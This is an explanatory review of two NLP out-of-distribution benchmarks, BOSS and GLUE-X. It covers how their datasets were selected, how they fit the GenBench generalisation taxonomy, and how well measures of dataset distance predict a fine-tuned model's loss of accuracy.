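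The score also depends on which part of each example goes into SimCSE. Yuan and colleagues used only the premises for inference and only the passages for question answering, so a new way of writing hypotheses or questions has no effect on the score. They also used a different version of SimCSE for inference, because the usual one had been trained on inference datasets and might have given biased results. Inference scores are therefore not on the same scale as scores for the other tasks.

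### Sentiment analysis, step by step

There were seven candidates for sentiment analysis: Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp.

Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon as the ID dataset for its size and its 29 product categories. Because the full collection was too big to train on conveniently and some categories were far larger than others, they cut the large categories to 20,000 reviews each. They then set aside a tenth of the remaining one-, three- and five-star reviews for testing. They cut both Amazon's and Yelp's training sets to 10,000 reviews per class, so in the experiments Amazon's advantage over Yelp was more variety than size. DSC and IMDb would have been poor choices for training because they have no neutral class.

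DSC also couldn't serve as an OOD dataset, since it too consists of Amazon product reviews. The other five come from elsewhere, and the model trained on Amazon got these scores on them:

| Candidate | Score | Change from 90.94 on Amazon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | −43.56 | Kept |
| SemEval | 49.90 | −41.04 | Kept |
| SST | 75.16 | −15.78 | Kept |
| Yelp | 89.25 | −1.69 | Excluded |
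| IMDb | 92.69 | +1.75 | Excluded |

The third criterion rules out Yelp and IMDb. The model's performance barely drops on them, so testing on them would show little about robustness. SST and IMDb both consist of film reviews, so the second criterion would have allowed only one of them anyway.

The score on IMDb is high partly because the dataset has no neutral reviews, which are presumably the hardest to classify. SST has a neutral class, and its single sentences offer fewer clues than a whole review. Yuan and colleagues divided SST's sentiment ratings into five equal bands and used only the lowest, middle and highest, which removed the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences. The 17.5-point difference in score between the two sets of film reviews illustrates how much a dataset's format can matter when the subject stays the same.

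Like Amazon, Yelp contains whole reviews and uses one, three and five stars as labels. Its reviews cover restaurants and other businesses instead of products, and the model's score fell by less than 2 points.

### Exceptions to the rules

Yuan and colleagues did not apply the similarity rule in the same way to every dataset. The clearest cases are in this table.

| ID dataset | Candidate | Similarity to ID | Score | Decision |
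|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | AdvCivil | 95.17 | 57.47 | Kept |
| | AbuseAnalyzer | 79.60 | 74.41 | Excluded as too similar |
| | OLID | 76.20 | 85.00 | Excluded as too similar |
| MNLI | WANLI | 85.23 | 63.32 | Kept |
| | CB | 68.11 | 63.40 | Excluded as too similar |
| | SNLI | 47.42 | 87.32 | Excluded as too similar |
| Few-NERD | CrossNER | 87.47 | 66.63 | Excluded for its source |
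| | CoNLL | 73.76 | 69.10 | Kept |
| SQuAD | AdversarialQA | 96.29 | 51.19 | Kept |
| | Natural Questions | 73.50 | 64.54 | Excluded as too similar |
| | SQuAD Shifts | 42.83 | 89.02 | Excluded as too easy |

BOSS includes AdvCivil, WANLI and AdversarialQA, although each is more similar to its ID dataset than the candidates excluded for being too similar. Yuan and colleagues considered this similarity reasonable because AdvCivil is an edited version of Civil Comments, WANLI's makers started from MNLI, and AdversarialQA's annotators wrote new questions in the setting of SQuAD to expose the weaknesses of models trained on it.

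This explains why the scores are high, but it doesn't show that the datasets meet the second criterion, which requires a different source. CrossNER was excluded because it and Few-NERD both draw on Wikipedia. A better defence is that similarity scores don't capture what changed in these datasets. The score for AdversarialQA compares only the passages, which hardly changed, although the questions did. Typos in AdvCivil may also make a text much harder to classify without moving the average embedding far. If so, the three datasets belong in the suite because they test something other than a change of topic, but then a low similarity score can't be a general requirement.

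CB is the hardest exclusion to justify. It is less similar to MNLI than WANLI is, and the model scores almost the same on CB and WANLI. Its small size, about 300 items, would have been a better reason to leave it out. Excluding Natural Questions is also debatable, since the model does nearly as badly on it as on NewsQA, which BOSS kept.

BOSS also sets no fixed limit for similarity. SNLI was rejected as too similar at 47.42, while CoNLL was accepted at 73.76, slightly above Natural Questions. The change of SimCSE version explains some of the difference between inference and the other tasks. CoNLL may also have stayed because there was nothing to replace it. Named entity recognition had only four candidates apart from the ID dataset, so once CrossNER was excluded, the other three filled all the places and the difficulty criterion played no part in the choice. The model did worse on CrossNER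 than on CoNLL, which was kept, although Yuan and colleagues write that the performance results also support excluding CrossNER.

When the criteria conflicted, Yuan and colleagues gave more weight to difficulty. SQuAD Shifts takes its passages from Amazon, Reddit and the New York Times as well as Wikipedia. It was the candidate least similar to SQuAD, and so the best choice by the second criterion. But its questions had been created by the same procedure as SQuAD's, and the model lost only 4 points, so they rejected it as the least challenging.

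These decisions affect the results. Suppose the similarity rule had excluded the three derived datasets, and the next hardest candidate that passed the other tests had replaced each one.

| Task | Dataset removed | Replacement | Published OOD average | OOD average after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | AdvCivil (57.47) | Hate Speech (80.43) | 63.36 | 71.01 |
| Inference | WANLI (63.32) | DocNLI (75.67) | 45.52 | 49.64 |
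| Question answering | AdversarialQA (51.19) | SQuAD Shifts (89.02) | 50.81 | 63.42 |

Without the exceptions, the average rises by 7.7 points for toxicity, 4.1 for inference and 12.6 for question answering. The model would still lose a great deal on each task, so the exceptions account for only part of the losses.

The difficulty criterion had no fixed threshold either. Yuan and colleagues dismissed BioNLI and DocNLI because the model's performance fell little on them, but it fell by 11.8 and 13.7 points, more than the 10.8 points on CoNLL. They also say that performance drops by more than 20 points on all three chosen toxicity datasets, but the scores they cite give a drop of 18.3 points on ToxiGen (87.15 − 68.83). That drop exceeds 20 points only in the paper's second set of toxicity scores, where it is 22.9, so the claim may date from a version of the experiment that used those scores.

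Later descriptions tend to leave out the exceptions. *Robustness in Large Language Models* summarises the protocol as requiring both low similarity and a significant drop in performance, which is wrong for AdvCivil, WANLI and AdversarialQA. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) groups BOSS with benchmarks whose shifts come from differences in where the data was collected, although AdvCivil's texts come from the ID dataset. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites BOSS as an example of choosing dataset pairs systematically. That is fair in comparison with ad hoc splits, since Yuan and colleagues published the candidates, the scores and the code for repeating the selection, but they used their own judgement to decide which datasets could be exceptions.

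### Later uses

Several groups have adopted BOSS's selection of datasets unchanged. *SAFT* (2024) uses all five tasks to test a fine-tuning method. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) uses BOSS datasets to test models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses only the sentiment and toxicity splits to test whether rewriting an input helps a model classify it, and deliberately does not examine what makes these datasets hard.

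BOSS has also influenced which datasets are treated as OOD in other work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* studies a different problem, detecting inputs that are unlike the training data. It treats ToxiGen as OOD for a model trained on Civil Comments, and cites BOSS as the reason. It calls the pair "near-OOD" because both datasets contain toxic text.

Other researchers still choose their own pairs of training and test datasets. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses SNLI to test models trained on MNLI, Yelp for models trained on film reviews, and Natural Questions for models trained on SQuAD 2.0. BOSS had excluded all three test sets, SNLI and Natural Questions because they were too similar and Yelp because it was too easy. The 2026 paper also trains its named entity models on CoNLL, which BOSS uses as an OOD dataset.

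## Which kinds of generalisation do these suites cover?

Both suites mainly test whether a fine-tuned model can handle text from another domain, with a different subject or style. BOSS also has six datasets that test whether models rely on misleading patterns or fail on text made to be difficult, while GLUE-X has only one clear dataset of this kind, HANS. Neither suite covers other languages, unfamiliar tasks or new combinations of familiar words.

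These distinctions come from the GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues set out in 2022 in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* to classify tests of generalisation. They noted that their work did not supply standard data for such tests, and Yang and colleagues presented GLUE-X as a first attempt to provide it.

### The five axes of the GenBench taxonomy

The taxonomy describes each experiment on five axes: motivation, generalisation type, shift type, shift source and shift locus.

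The motivation is the reason for running the test. Researchers with a practical motivation want to know where a model can be used or how to improve it. Those with a cognitive motivation compare models with people, or use models to learn about human language. Those with an intrinsic motivation ask whether the model has learned the task in the intended way. The fairness and inclusivity motivation covers tests of whether a model works for different groups of people, and studies of learning from little data, which matters for languages with few digital texts. An experiment can have several motivations, so Hupkes and colleagues classify it by the main one its authors give.

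The generalisation type is the ability that the test is meant to measure.

| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Understand new combinations of known parts | Training includes "walk", "walk twice" and "jump"; the test includes "jump twice" |
| Structural | Handle grammatical forms missing from the training data | Give the plural of an invented noun: one wug, two wugs |
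| Cross-task | Use what it has learned on a different task | Training covers sentiment and summaries; the test is toxicity detection |
| Cross-lingual | Do the same task in another language | Labelled reviews in English, test reviews in Japanese |
| Cross-domain | Do the same task on another subject or in another style | Product reviews, then tweets |
| Robustness | Ignore patterns that predict the label only in the training data | Rate "I am a gay man" as harmless, although "gay" often appears in toxic training comments |

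The shift type is the statistical change between two sets of data. Covariate shift has its usual meaning of a change in P(X) alone, but label shift here means a change in P(Y|X) alone. In a full shift both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, for example when researchers pretrain a model on music to see whether this helps it learn a language. Two more values cover studies that don't fit these definitions. A shift is "assumed" if researchers claim to test generalisation but never examine how the test data relate to the training data. "Multiple shifts" means the data change at more than one stage, such as before fine-tuning and again before the test.

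The shift source depends on how much control the experimenter has over the data. The taxonomy treats all the data in an experiment as coming from one base distribution over texts X, labels Y and some property τ, such as length. A rule f then selects the training data by that property:

P_train(X, Y) = P_base(X, Y | f_train(τ) = true)

One rule, f_train, selects the training data, and a second, f_test, selects the test data. For example, f_train might accept sentences of up to 20 words and f_test only longer ones. This is partitioned natural data, because the sentences are real but the experimenter decides how to divide them. In a naturally occurring shift, such as from reviews to tweets, the experimenter controls neither the texts nor the division. In a generated shift, one of the two sets is natural and somebody constructs the other for a purpose, as with HANS. In fully generated data, both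 sets are constructed, often from a small artificial grammar, so the experimenter has the most control.

The shift locus is the stage at which the data change. "Train–test" applies to a model that is trained on one dataset and tested on another. "Finetune train–test" means the same change for a model that was pretrained first. In a "pretrain–train" experiment, the change comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the final test is ID. "Pretrain–test" covers models that are tested without further training after pretraining, as in most experiments with prompts. An experiment with changes at several stages has "multiple loci".

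### Common and rare tests

To find out what researchers were testing, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology, for papers with "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract, in British or American spelling. One annotator classified each paper on all five axes, a second checked the labels, and a third helped settle remaining disagreements. The preprint covers 619 experiments from 449 papers. The journal version, announced in November 2023, covers more than 700 (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

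Practical motivations were by far the most common, and only 3% of the studies were motivated by fairness. Cross-domain tests made up over 30%, followed by robustness, cross-task and compositional tests, while structural and cross-lingual tests were the rarest. Nearly half of the studies used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. In most studies, the shift was between training (or fine-tuning) and testing.

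The vast majority of studies considered covariate shift, but the share with assumed shifts had grown over the previous five years. Hupkes and colleagues call this growth a move in the wrong direction and attribute it mainly to large pretraining datasets, which are hard to analyse and often secret.

Studies did not always use data that suited their aims. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used artificially split or fully generated data, which may reveal little about how a model performs in real use. Researchers also tested compositional generalisation mainly on fully generated data, although their most common stated reason for studying it was practical.

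### Evaluation cards for GLUE-X and BOSS

Hupkes and colleagues also designed an evaluation card, a form on which authors mark where their experiments fall on each axis. A card can record several experiments, and it lists shifts at different stages separately instead of grouping them as "multiple".

Filled in by these rules, the card for GLUE-X looks like this:

| Axis | Fifteen of the 16 shift pairs | RTE to HANS | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with prompts |
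|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | Practical | Practical |
| Generalisation type | Cross-domain | Robustness | Mostly cross-domain |
| Shift type | Covariate at fine-tuning; label before it | Covariate at fine-tuning; label before it | Assumed |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring | Generated | Mostly naturally occurring |
| Shift locus | Finetune train–test and pretrain–train | Finetune train–test and pretrain–train | Pretrain–test |

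Yang and colleagues' motivation was practical, since they were concerned about the use of models in the real world and compared ways of making them more robust. They also asked the intrinsic question of whether high GLUE scores reflect real understanding, but most of their experiments compare models and training methods.

The GLUE-X paper describes the benchmark as a test of domain generalisation, which fits most of its dataset pairs. HANS is different because its makers built it to expose a shortcut. The step from CoLA to the Grammar Test is better labelled "cross-domain" than "structural". Although both datasets are about grammar, nobody removed particular constructions from CoLA to see whether models could handle them anyway.

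Under the GenBench rules, GLUE-X has two loci because comparing many pretrained models also counts as testing how well each kind of pretraining carries over to fine-tuning. The shift between pretraining and fine-tuning is a label shift, because the model goes from predicting words to choosing between classes. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not fine-tuned and their training data are not public, so their shift is only assumed.

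The card for BOSS separates the nine test sets of ordinary text from the six that people or models made for testing or training classifiers:

| Axis | Nine natural test sets | Six generated test sets | Prompted models such as LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | Practical | Practical |
| Generalisation type | Cross-domain | Robustness | Cross-domain and robustness |
| Shift type | Covariate | Covariate, with doubts about AdvCivil | Assumed |
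| Shift source | Naturally occurring | Generated | Both |
| Shift locus | Finetune train–test | Finetune train–test | Pretrain–test |

BOSS's motivation is practical because Yuan and colleagues wanted test sets hard enough to show whether methods improve robustness. Its toxicity data could also support a fairness test, since ToxiGen covers 13 minority groups. But a single accuracy score for a dataset can't show whether a model does worse on comments about one group than another. Hupkes and colleagues point to worst-group accuracy for this purpose, which is the model's score on the group it handles worst.

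The six generated sets are DynaSent, AdvCivil, ToxiGen, ANLI, WANLI and AdversarialQA. "Robustness" is the closest type for all six, though it fits ToxiGen and WANLI less well because their texts also differ from the training data in ordinary ways. The scores given earlier come from one model per task, so their locus is finetune train–test. A comparison of several pretrained models on BOSS would also need the pretrain–train mark.

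"Covariate" is the least certain mark on both cards. GenBench treats a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same, although Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that such a change can affect the labels too. The label types in GLUE-X match, but annotators may have applied the labels differently. BOSS's similarity scores give some evidence about P(X) but none about P(Y|X). The shift type is therefore largely an assumption, even though the rules reserve the "assumed" box for other cases.

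Classified this way, both suites fall mainly into the most common category on every axis. They use more tasks and datasets than most earlier work, but they don't fill the gaps the survey found.

Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that compare natural and generated shifts directly, and BOSS helps to fill this gap. Four of its tasks have both kinds of test set. On these tasks, T5 lost an average of 36.3 points on the six natural sets and 35.5 on the six generated ones. The ranges were also similar, from 15.8 to 55.7 points for natural sets and from 18.3 to 53.2 for generated ones. Natural shifts can therefore be as damaging as generated ones, but these results don't show that they usually are, because Yuan and colleagues chose datasets partly for their low scores.

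### Bias, domain and adversarial tests

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler classification with three categories: dataset biases, domain generalisation and adversarial robustness. It treats all three as forms of covariate shift and compares how researchers create and score each kind of test.

To test domain generalisation, researchers use existing data from another genre or population. To test for dataset bias, they use examples on which a known shortcut fails, or examples that remain after a program filters out those that are easy for a simple classifier. To test adversarial robustness, they use an attack that edits a text until the model under test gets it wrong.

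The scoring differs too. Domain and bias tests use ordinary metrics such as accuracy, and researchers look at the drop from ID data. That makes little sense for an attack, which produces only examples that the model gets wrong. The usual measure is instead the attack success rate:

attack success rate = number of test items successfully attacked / number of test items

If an attack finds a misleading edit for 300 of 1,000 reviews, its success rate is 30%. Researchers also count how many times the attack queried the model, since a model that errs on the first edit is weaker than one that errs only after hundreds.

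Li and colleagues use a separate name, adversarial transferability, for testing one model on examples made to fool another. These examples form a fixed dataset, so accuracy is again a meaningful measure. The distinction matters for BOSS because its adversarial examples were fixed before Yuan and colleagues tested their models.

| Shift pair | GenBench type and source | Category in Li and colleagues |
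|---|---|---|
| Amazon to SemEval | Cross-domain, natural | Domain generalisation |
| RTE to HANS | Robustness, generated | Dataset bias |
| MNLI to ANLI | Robustness, generated | Adversarial transferability |
| Civil Comments to AdvCivil | Robustness, generated | Adversarial transferability |
| MNLI to WANLI | Robustness, generated | No clear category |

GenBench classifies HANS and ANLI the same way by type and source, even though HANS targets one known shortcut and ANLI contains examples that fooled certain models for many different reasons. The three-way scheme separates the two, but it has no obvious place for machine-written data such as WANLI. It also leaves out shifts between languages or tasks, and doesn't record the stage at which a shift occurs.

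Li and colleagues also divide the features of a text into semantic, background and biased features. A semantic feature s gives information about the label y, so P(s|y) ≠ P(s). A background feature, such as writing style, gives none, so P(s|y) = P(s). Biased features, such as the negation words in inference data, look informative in the training data but are not in general. GenBench calls a change in any of these a covariate shift. The finer division gives a better idea of why a model failed, but applying it to a real dataset requires knowing which features matter for the task in general, which is often unclear.

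### Weaknesses of the taxonomy

The GenBench taxonomy's most serious weakness for judging these suites is that it ignores the size of a shift. It classifies the shift from MNLI's matched section to its mismatched section the same way as the shift from MNLI to ContractNLI, as cross-domain, covariate, naturally occurring and finetune train–test. BERT lost 0.8 points on the first shift, and T5 lost 52.3 on the second. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a measure of difficulty, but they warn that differences between distributions are hard to quantify.

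The taxonomy also has no separate category for a change in class balance. In the earlier example of two forums with different shares of toxic comments, toxic wording is also more common on one forum than on the other, so P(X) changes along with P(Y|X). The taxonomy defines this as a full shift, the same category as going from music to language. The shift from Civil Comments to AdvCivil may be such a case. Li and colleagues include changes in P(Y) in their definition of distribution shift and warn that some ways of making test data can cause these changes unintentionally.

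Domain generalisation and robustness are also hard to separate. Hupkes and colleagues cite poor transfer between inference datasets as an example of a robustness problem, whereas Li and colleagues classify transfer from MNLI to SNLI as domain generalisation. The domain label fits because SNLI's premises are image captions, but robustness is also plausible because both datasets contain artefacts of how crowdworkers wrote them. The loss of accuracy alone doesn't show which label is right.

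The survey's search would find a paper with "robustness" in its title, like the one on BOSS, only if the abstract mentioned generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues think the search probably missed work on fairness and on transfer between languages for this reason, so its percentages may understate the amount of work in those areas.

### The GenBench workshops

Hupkes and other researchers also organised two workshops to collect new tests. The first, GenBench (2023), took place in Singapore. It accepted 11 main papers, six extended abstracts and seven papers for a "collaborative benchmarking task", which invited researchers to contribute difficult tests of generalisation. The long-term aim was a shared platform for these tests, with a leaderboard.

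Several contributions went beyond the kinds of shift in GLUE-X and BOSS. In the GenBench proceedings, Züfle, Dankers and Titov split hate speech datasets in a new way, grouping texts by a model's internal representations and using the groups to separate training data from test data. Four pretrained models failed badly on the new test sets, and a split made with one model was also hard for others. No visible property of the texts explained the difficulty, so a reader could easily mistake such a test for an ordinary ID test.

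Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo split translated speeches from the European Parliament so that the training and test sets had different patterns of grammatical relations between words. This produces a compositional test from natural text, which the survey had found to be uncommon. Another entry, GenCodeSearchNet, tests whether models can match English descriptions to computer code, including code in R, which such tests often neglect. It won GenBench's best paper award. In the main track, Stepanova and Ross tested misinformation detectors on posts from periods missing from the training data, and F1 fell by 7–8%. Neither GLUE-X nor BOSS isolates the effect of time in this way.

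The second GenBench workshop, held in Miami in 2024, limited its benchmarking task to large language models. The organisers asked for new versions of three popular tests: MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and SiQA (social situations). Each new version had to differ more than the original did from one of three public collections of training text, by a measure that the entrants designed. Anyone can search these collections, so readers can check the shift instead of assuming it. But the workshop accepted only two papers for the task, down from seven the year before.

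The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench) seems not to have been held since 2024. In April 2026 its ACL Anthology page listed proceedings only for 2023 and 2024, and in October 2025 the project's website was still announcing the 2024 event. It is unclear whether researchers were still using the GenBench evaluation cards in 2025 and 2026.

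## Does the distance between two datasets predict the loss of accuracy?

The distance between two datasets predicts the loss of accuracy only weakly, and in some tasks hardly at all. It has predicted losses fairly well for sentiment models trained on one kind of review and tested on another, but poorly in natural language inference and question answering. In BOSS, some of the datasets closest to the training data are among the hardest.

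The papers behind both suites assume some link between distance and accuracy loss. Yuan and colleagues preferred OOD datasets with low similarity scores, and Yang and colleagues write that accuracy on GLUE-X falls further as the shift grows. They support this with charts of the distances between datasets but don't calculate a correlation between the distances and the losses.

### Three other measures of distance

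BOSS's similarity score compares average sentence embeddings. GLUE-X uses word overlap and maximum mean discrepancy instead, and many other studies use Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Word overlap has several versions. A common one, which Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) describe in *Domain Divergences*, is the share of the test data's vocabulary that also appears in the training data:

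overlap(S, T) = |V_S ∩ V_T| / |V_T|

V_S is the set of words in the training data, and V_T is the set of words in the test data. If the test data contained only the words "luv", "this", "phone" and "sooo", and the training data included "this" and "phone" but not the other two, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap does not depend on how often each word occurs.

Jensen–Shannon divergence does take frequency into account. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of all words in the two datasets that are the word w, and M(w) is the average of P(w) and Q(w), then

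JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the datasets have no words in common. Suppose two sets of reviews use only the words "battery" and "plot", with "battery" making up 90% of the words in one and 10% in the other. Their word overlap is complete, but their divergence is 0.53.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that is larger the more alike two embeddings are. For m texts x from one dataset and n texts y from the other, the formula is

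MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums do not pair any text with itself. MMD is large when texts resemble others in their own dataset more than those in the other dataset. GLUE-X takes its embeddings from models such as RoBERTa-base and averages the MMD over several samples of sentences.

MMD can detect differences that the similarity score misses. In the earlier example with football and cooking, two different datasets had a similarity score of 100. With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) and large datasets, MMD² is

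0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.746 = 0.192

which correctly shows that the datasets differ.

Word overlap and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "The judge thanked the lawyer" from "The lawyer thanked the judge". They also treat "luv" and "love" as unrelated. MMD avoids these problems only if the embeddings reflect word order and place "luv" near "love", and its value depends on the choice of kernel.

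None of these measures uses the labels. If someone swapped "positive" and "negative" throughout a test set, every distance would stay the same, but a model's accuracy would fall from, say, 90% to 10%. The distances also don't reflect smaller changes in labeling, such as a different idea of what counts as neutral. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, because checking it would take labels from the new domain. People usually measure distance because they don't have those labels.

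### A test with BOSS's own figures

Yuan and colleagues published a similarity score and a model score for every candidate dataset, including those they rejected, so readers can check whether models do better on more similar data.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For sentiment analysis, with Amazon as the ID dataset, the rankings are:

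| Candidate | Similarity to Amazon | Rank | Model's score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 86.02 | 1 | 95.63 | 1 | 0 |
| DynaSent | 57.30 | 2 | 47.38 | 6 | 16 |
| Yelp | 49.22 | 3 | 89.25 | 3 | 0 |
| IMDb | 36.67 | 4 | 92.69 | 2 | 4 |
| SST | 33.70 | 5 | 75.16 | 4 | 1 |
| SemEval | 24.74 | 6 | 49.90 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (6 × 35) = 0.37

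The table below shows the same calculation for the other tasks. The last two columns give the results without the adversarial dataset (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI or AdversarialQA) and without datasets that have two classes instead of three.

| Task | Candidates | ρ | Without the adversarial dataset | Without two-class datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6 | 0.37 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Toxicity | 7 | −0.32 | 0.09 | – |
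| Inference | 7 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Named entities | 4 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Question answering | 7 | −0.29 | −0.09 | – |

If similarity predicted performance well, all five correlations would be close to 1. Instead they average 0.08, and two are negative.

These samples are too small to show that there is no relationship. With seven datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.60 for named entities is even weaker evidence, because 5 of the 24 possible orders of four datasets would give a correlation at least that high.

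One or two datasets can also change the result greatly. A random guess is more likely to be right on the two-class datasets (DSC, IMDb, BioNLI and DocNLI), so their scores aren't fully comparable with the others. Excluding them makes similarity look like a worse predictor for sentiment and a better one for inference.

### Why similar data can be hard

DynaSent accounts for most of the mismatch in sentiment analysis. Without it, similarity ranks the other five datasets by loss of accuracy almost perfectly. Adversarial collection weakens the link with distance because people choose examples that a model gets wrong, and those examples need not differ in topic or style. In an extreme case, if a model answers 93% of 10,000 questions correctly and someone keeps only the 700 it gets wrong, the model scores zero on them even though they come from the same source and cover similar subjects.

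AdversarialQA is the clearest real example of similarity failing to predict performance. It is the candidate most similar to SQuAD, but the model's F1 is 42 points lower on it than on SQuAD, because its difficulty is in the questions and the similarity score covers only the passages. SQuAD Shifts is the least similar candidate but the easiest. Without these two datasets, the correlation for question answering rises from −0.29 to 0.60.

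Averaging a dataset into one point also hides how varied its texts are. *Domain Divergences* used silhouette coefficients to test whether texts are closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one. A coefficient near 1 means that the datasets form separate groups, and a negative one means that texts tend to be closer to another dataset. The coefficients ranged from −0.28 to 0.02, so the datasets overlapped heavily.

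A similar problem appears in *JE-IRT* (2025), which tests predictions about language models on benchmarks left out of training. The average embedding of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was moderately similar to that of the other benchmarks, but the accuracy of the predictions still fell substantially when MMLU was left out. MMLU covers many subjects, so its average may be close to the others even though many of its questions are not.

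An alternative is to measure each test text separately. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares each test prompt with every training prompt and keeps the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. "The battery died" and "the battery died quickly" score 3/4. This method shows how much of a test set closely resembles something in the training data, but it still ignores meaning and labels.

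### Larger tests

*Domain Divergences* compares twelve measures of distance over 130 shifts. For each shift, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on one domain and recorded how much its score dropped on another. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. The table shows how well some of the measures correlated with the drop. The sign for word overlap is reversed so that a positive number always means that larger drops went with greater distances.

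| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Word overlap | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Classifier telling the domains apart | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found that simple word counts predicted the loss of accuracy about as well as more elaborate measures, while cosine was nearly useless. This casts doubt on BOSS's similarity score but doesn't test it directly, because they used different embeddings and calculated cosine from individual texts.

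Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, chose Jensen–Shannon divergence because of these results and tested it on seven tasks. They correlated it with two kinds of loss. The source drop compares a model's score on new data with its score on familiar data. The target drop compares its score on the new data with that of a model trained on such data. These are the results for fine-tuned models:

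| Task | Average drop | Correlation with target drop | Correlation with source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment about specific features | 22.99 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Writing titles | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Writing questions | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Inference | 2.72 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Summarising | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

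Distance predicts the target drop better, probably because the source drop also reflects how hard the new data is, which distance doesn't measure. For models that received only a few worked examples in their prompts, the correlation between distance and the target drop ranged from −0.08 to 0.26.

Some of the low correlations may be due to small losses. The question-answering domains were topics within Wikipedia, and the average drop between them was 0.6 points, so there was little to predict. Small losses can't explain the BOSS results, where losses for question answering ranged from 4 to 56 points.

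The strong result for sentiment may not apply widely either. Five of the six sentiment domains were kinds of Amazon product and the sixth was airline reviews, so a measure could get a high correlation largely by placing the airline reviews far from the rest.

Research on detecting AI-written text gives conflicting results. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a detector trained on one language model's text did better on another's when the two models' texts were harder to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755 in one setting. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the reverse for detectors trained on ChatGPT's text, whose performance tended to drop less on text from more distant models by all three of the paper's distance measures. This is possible because a text can be unlike ChatGPT's and still be easy to recognise as machine-written.

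For pretrained models, distance from the fine-tuning data may also be the wrong distance to measure, since the models have already seen so much other text. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) measured similarity to the pretraining data instead. This similarity predicted how well the model Pythia-6.9B did on versions of one task in different languages, but not across the varied tasks of the BIG-bench Lite benchmark. *LMD3* (2024) disputes such a firm conclusion and argues that a suitable measure can explain a significant part of the variation in performance.

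### Better predictors

Newer methods predict losses from models' behaviour instead of from the texts alone. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses the agreement between several fine-tuned models. For each pair of models, it measures how often they give the same answer on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data, and then fits a line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

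Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and applying it makes the relationship closer to a straight line. On many shifts, the same a and b also relate ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is −0.2, a model with 90% accuracy on ID data should get about 80% on OOD data.

The predictions were off by 2–3% of the true score for the shift from MNLI to SNLI, and by 1.6–6.6% on the four parts of SQuAD Shifts. A rival method based on the models' confidence was off by 24% on the Amazon part. But Yuan and colleagues had left both SNLI and SQuAD Shifts out of BOSS as too similar and too easy, so these results are weak evidence that the first method would work on harder shifts. It also needs models that differ enough from each other, and it is unreliable for models used without fine-tuning. Its published errors exclude shifts where the agreement line fits poorly,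 and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* warns that the relationship doesn't hold for every kind of shift.

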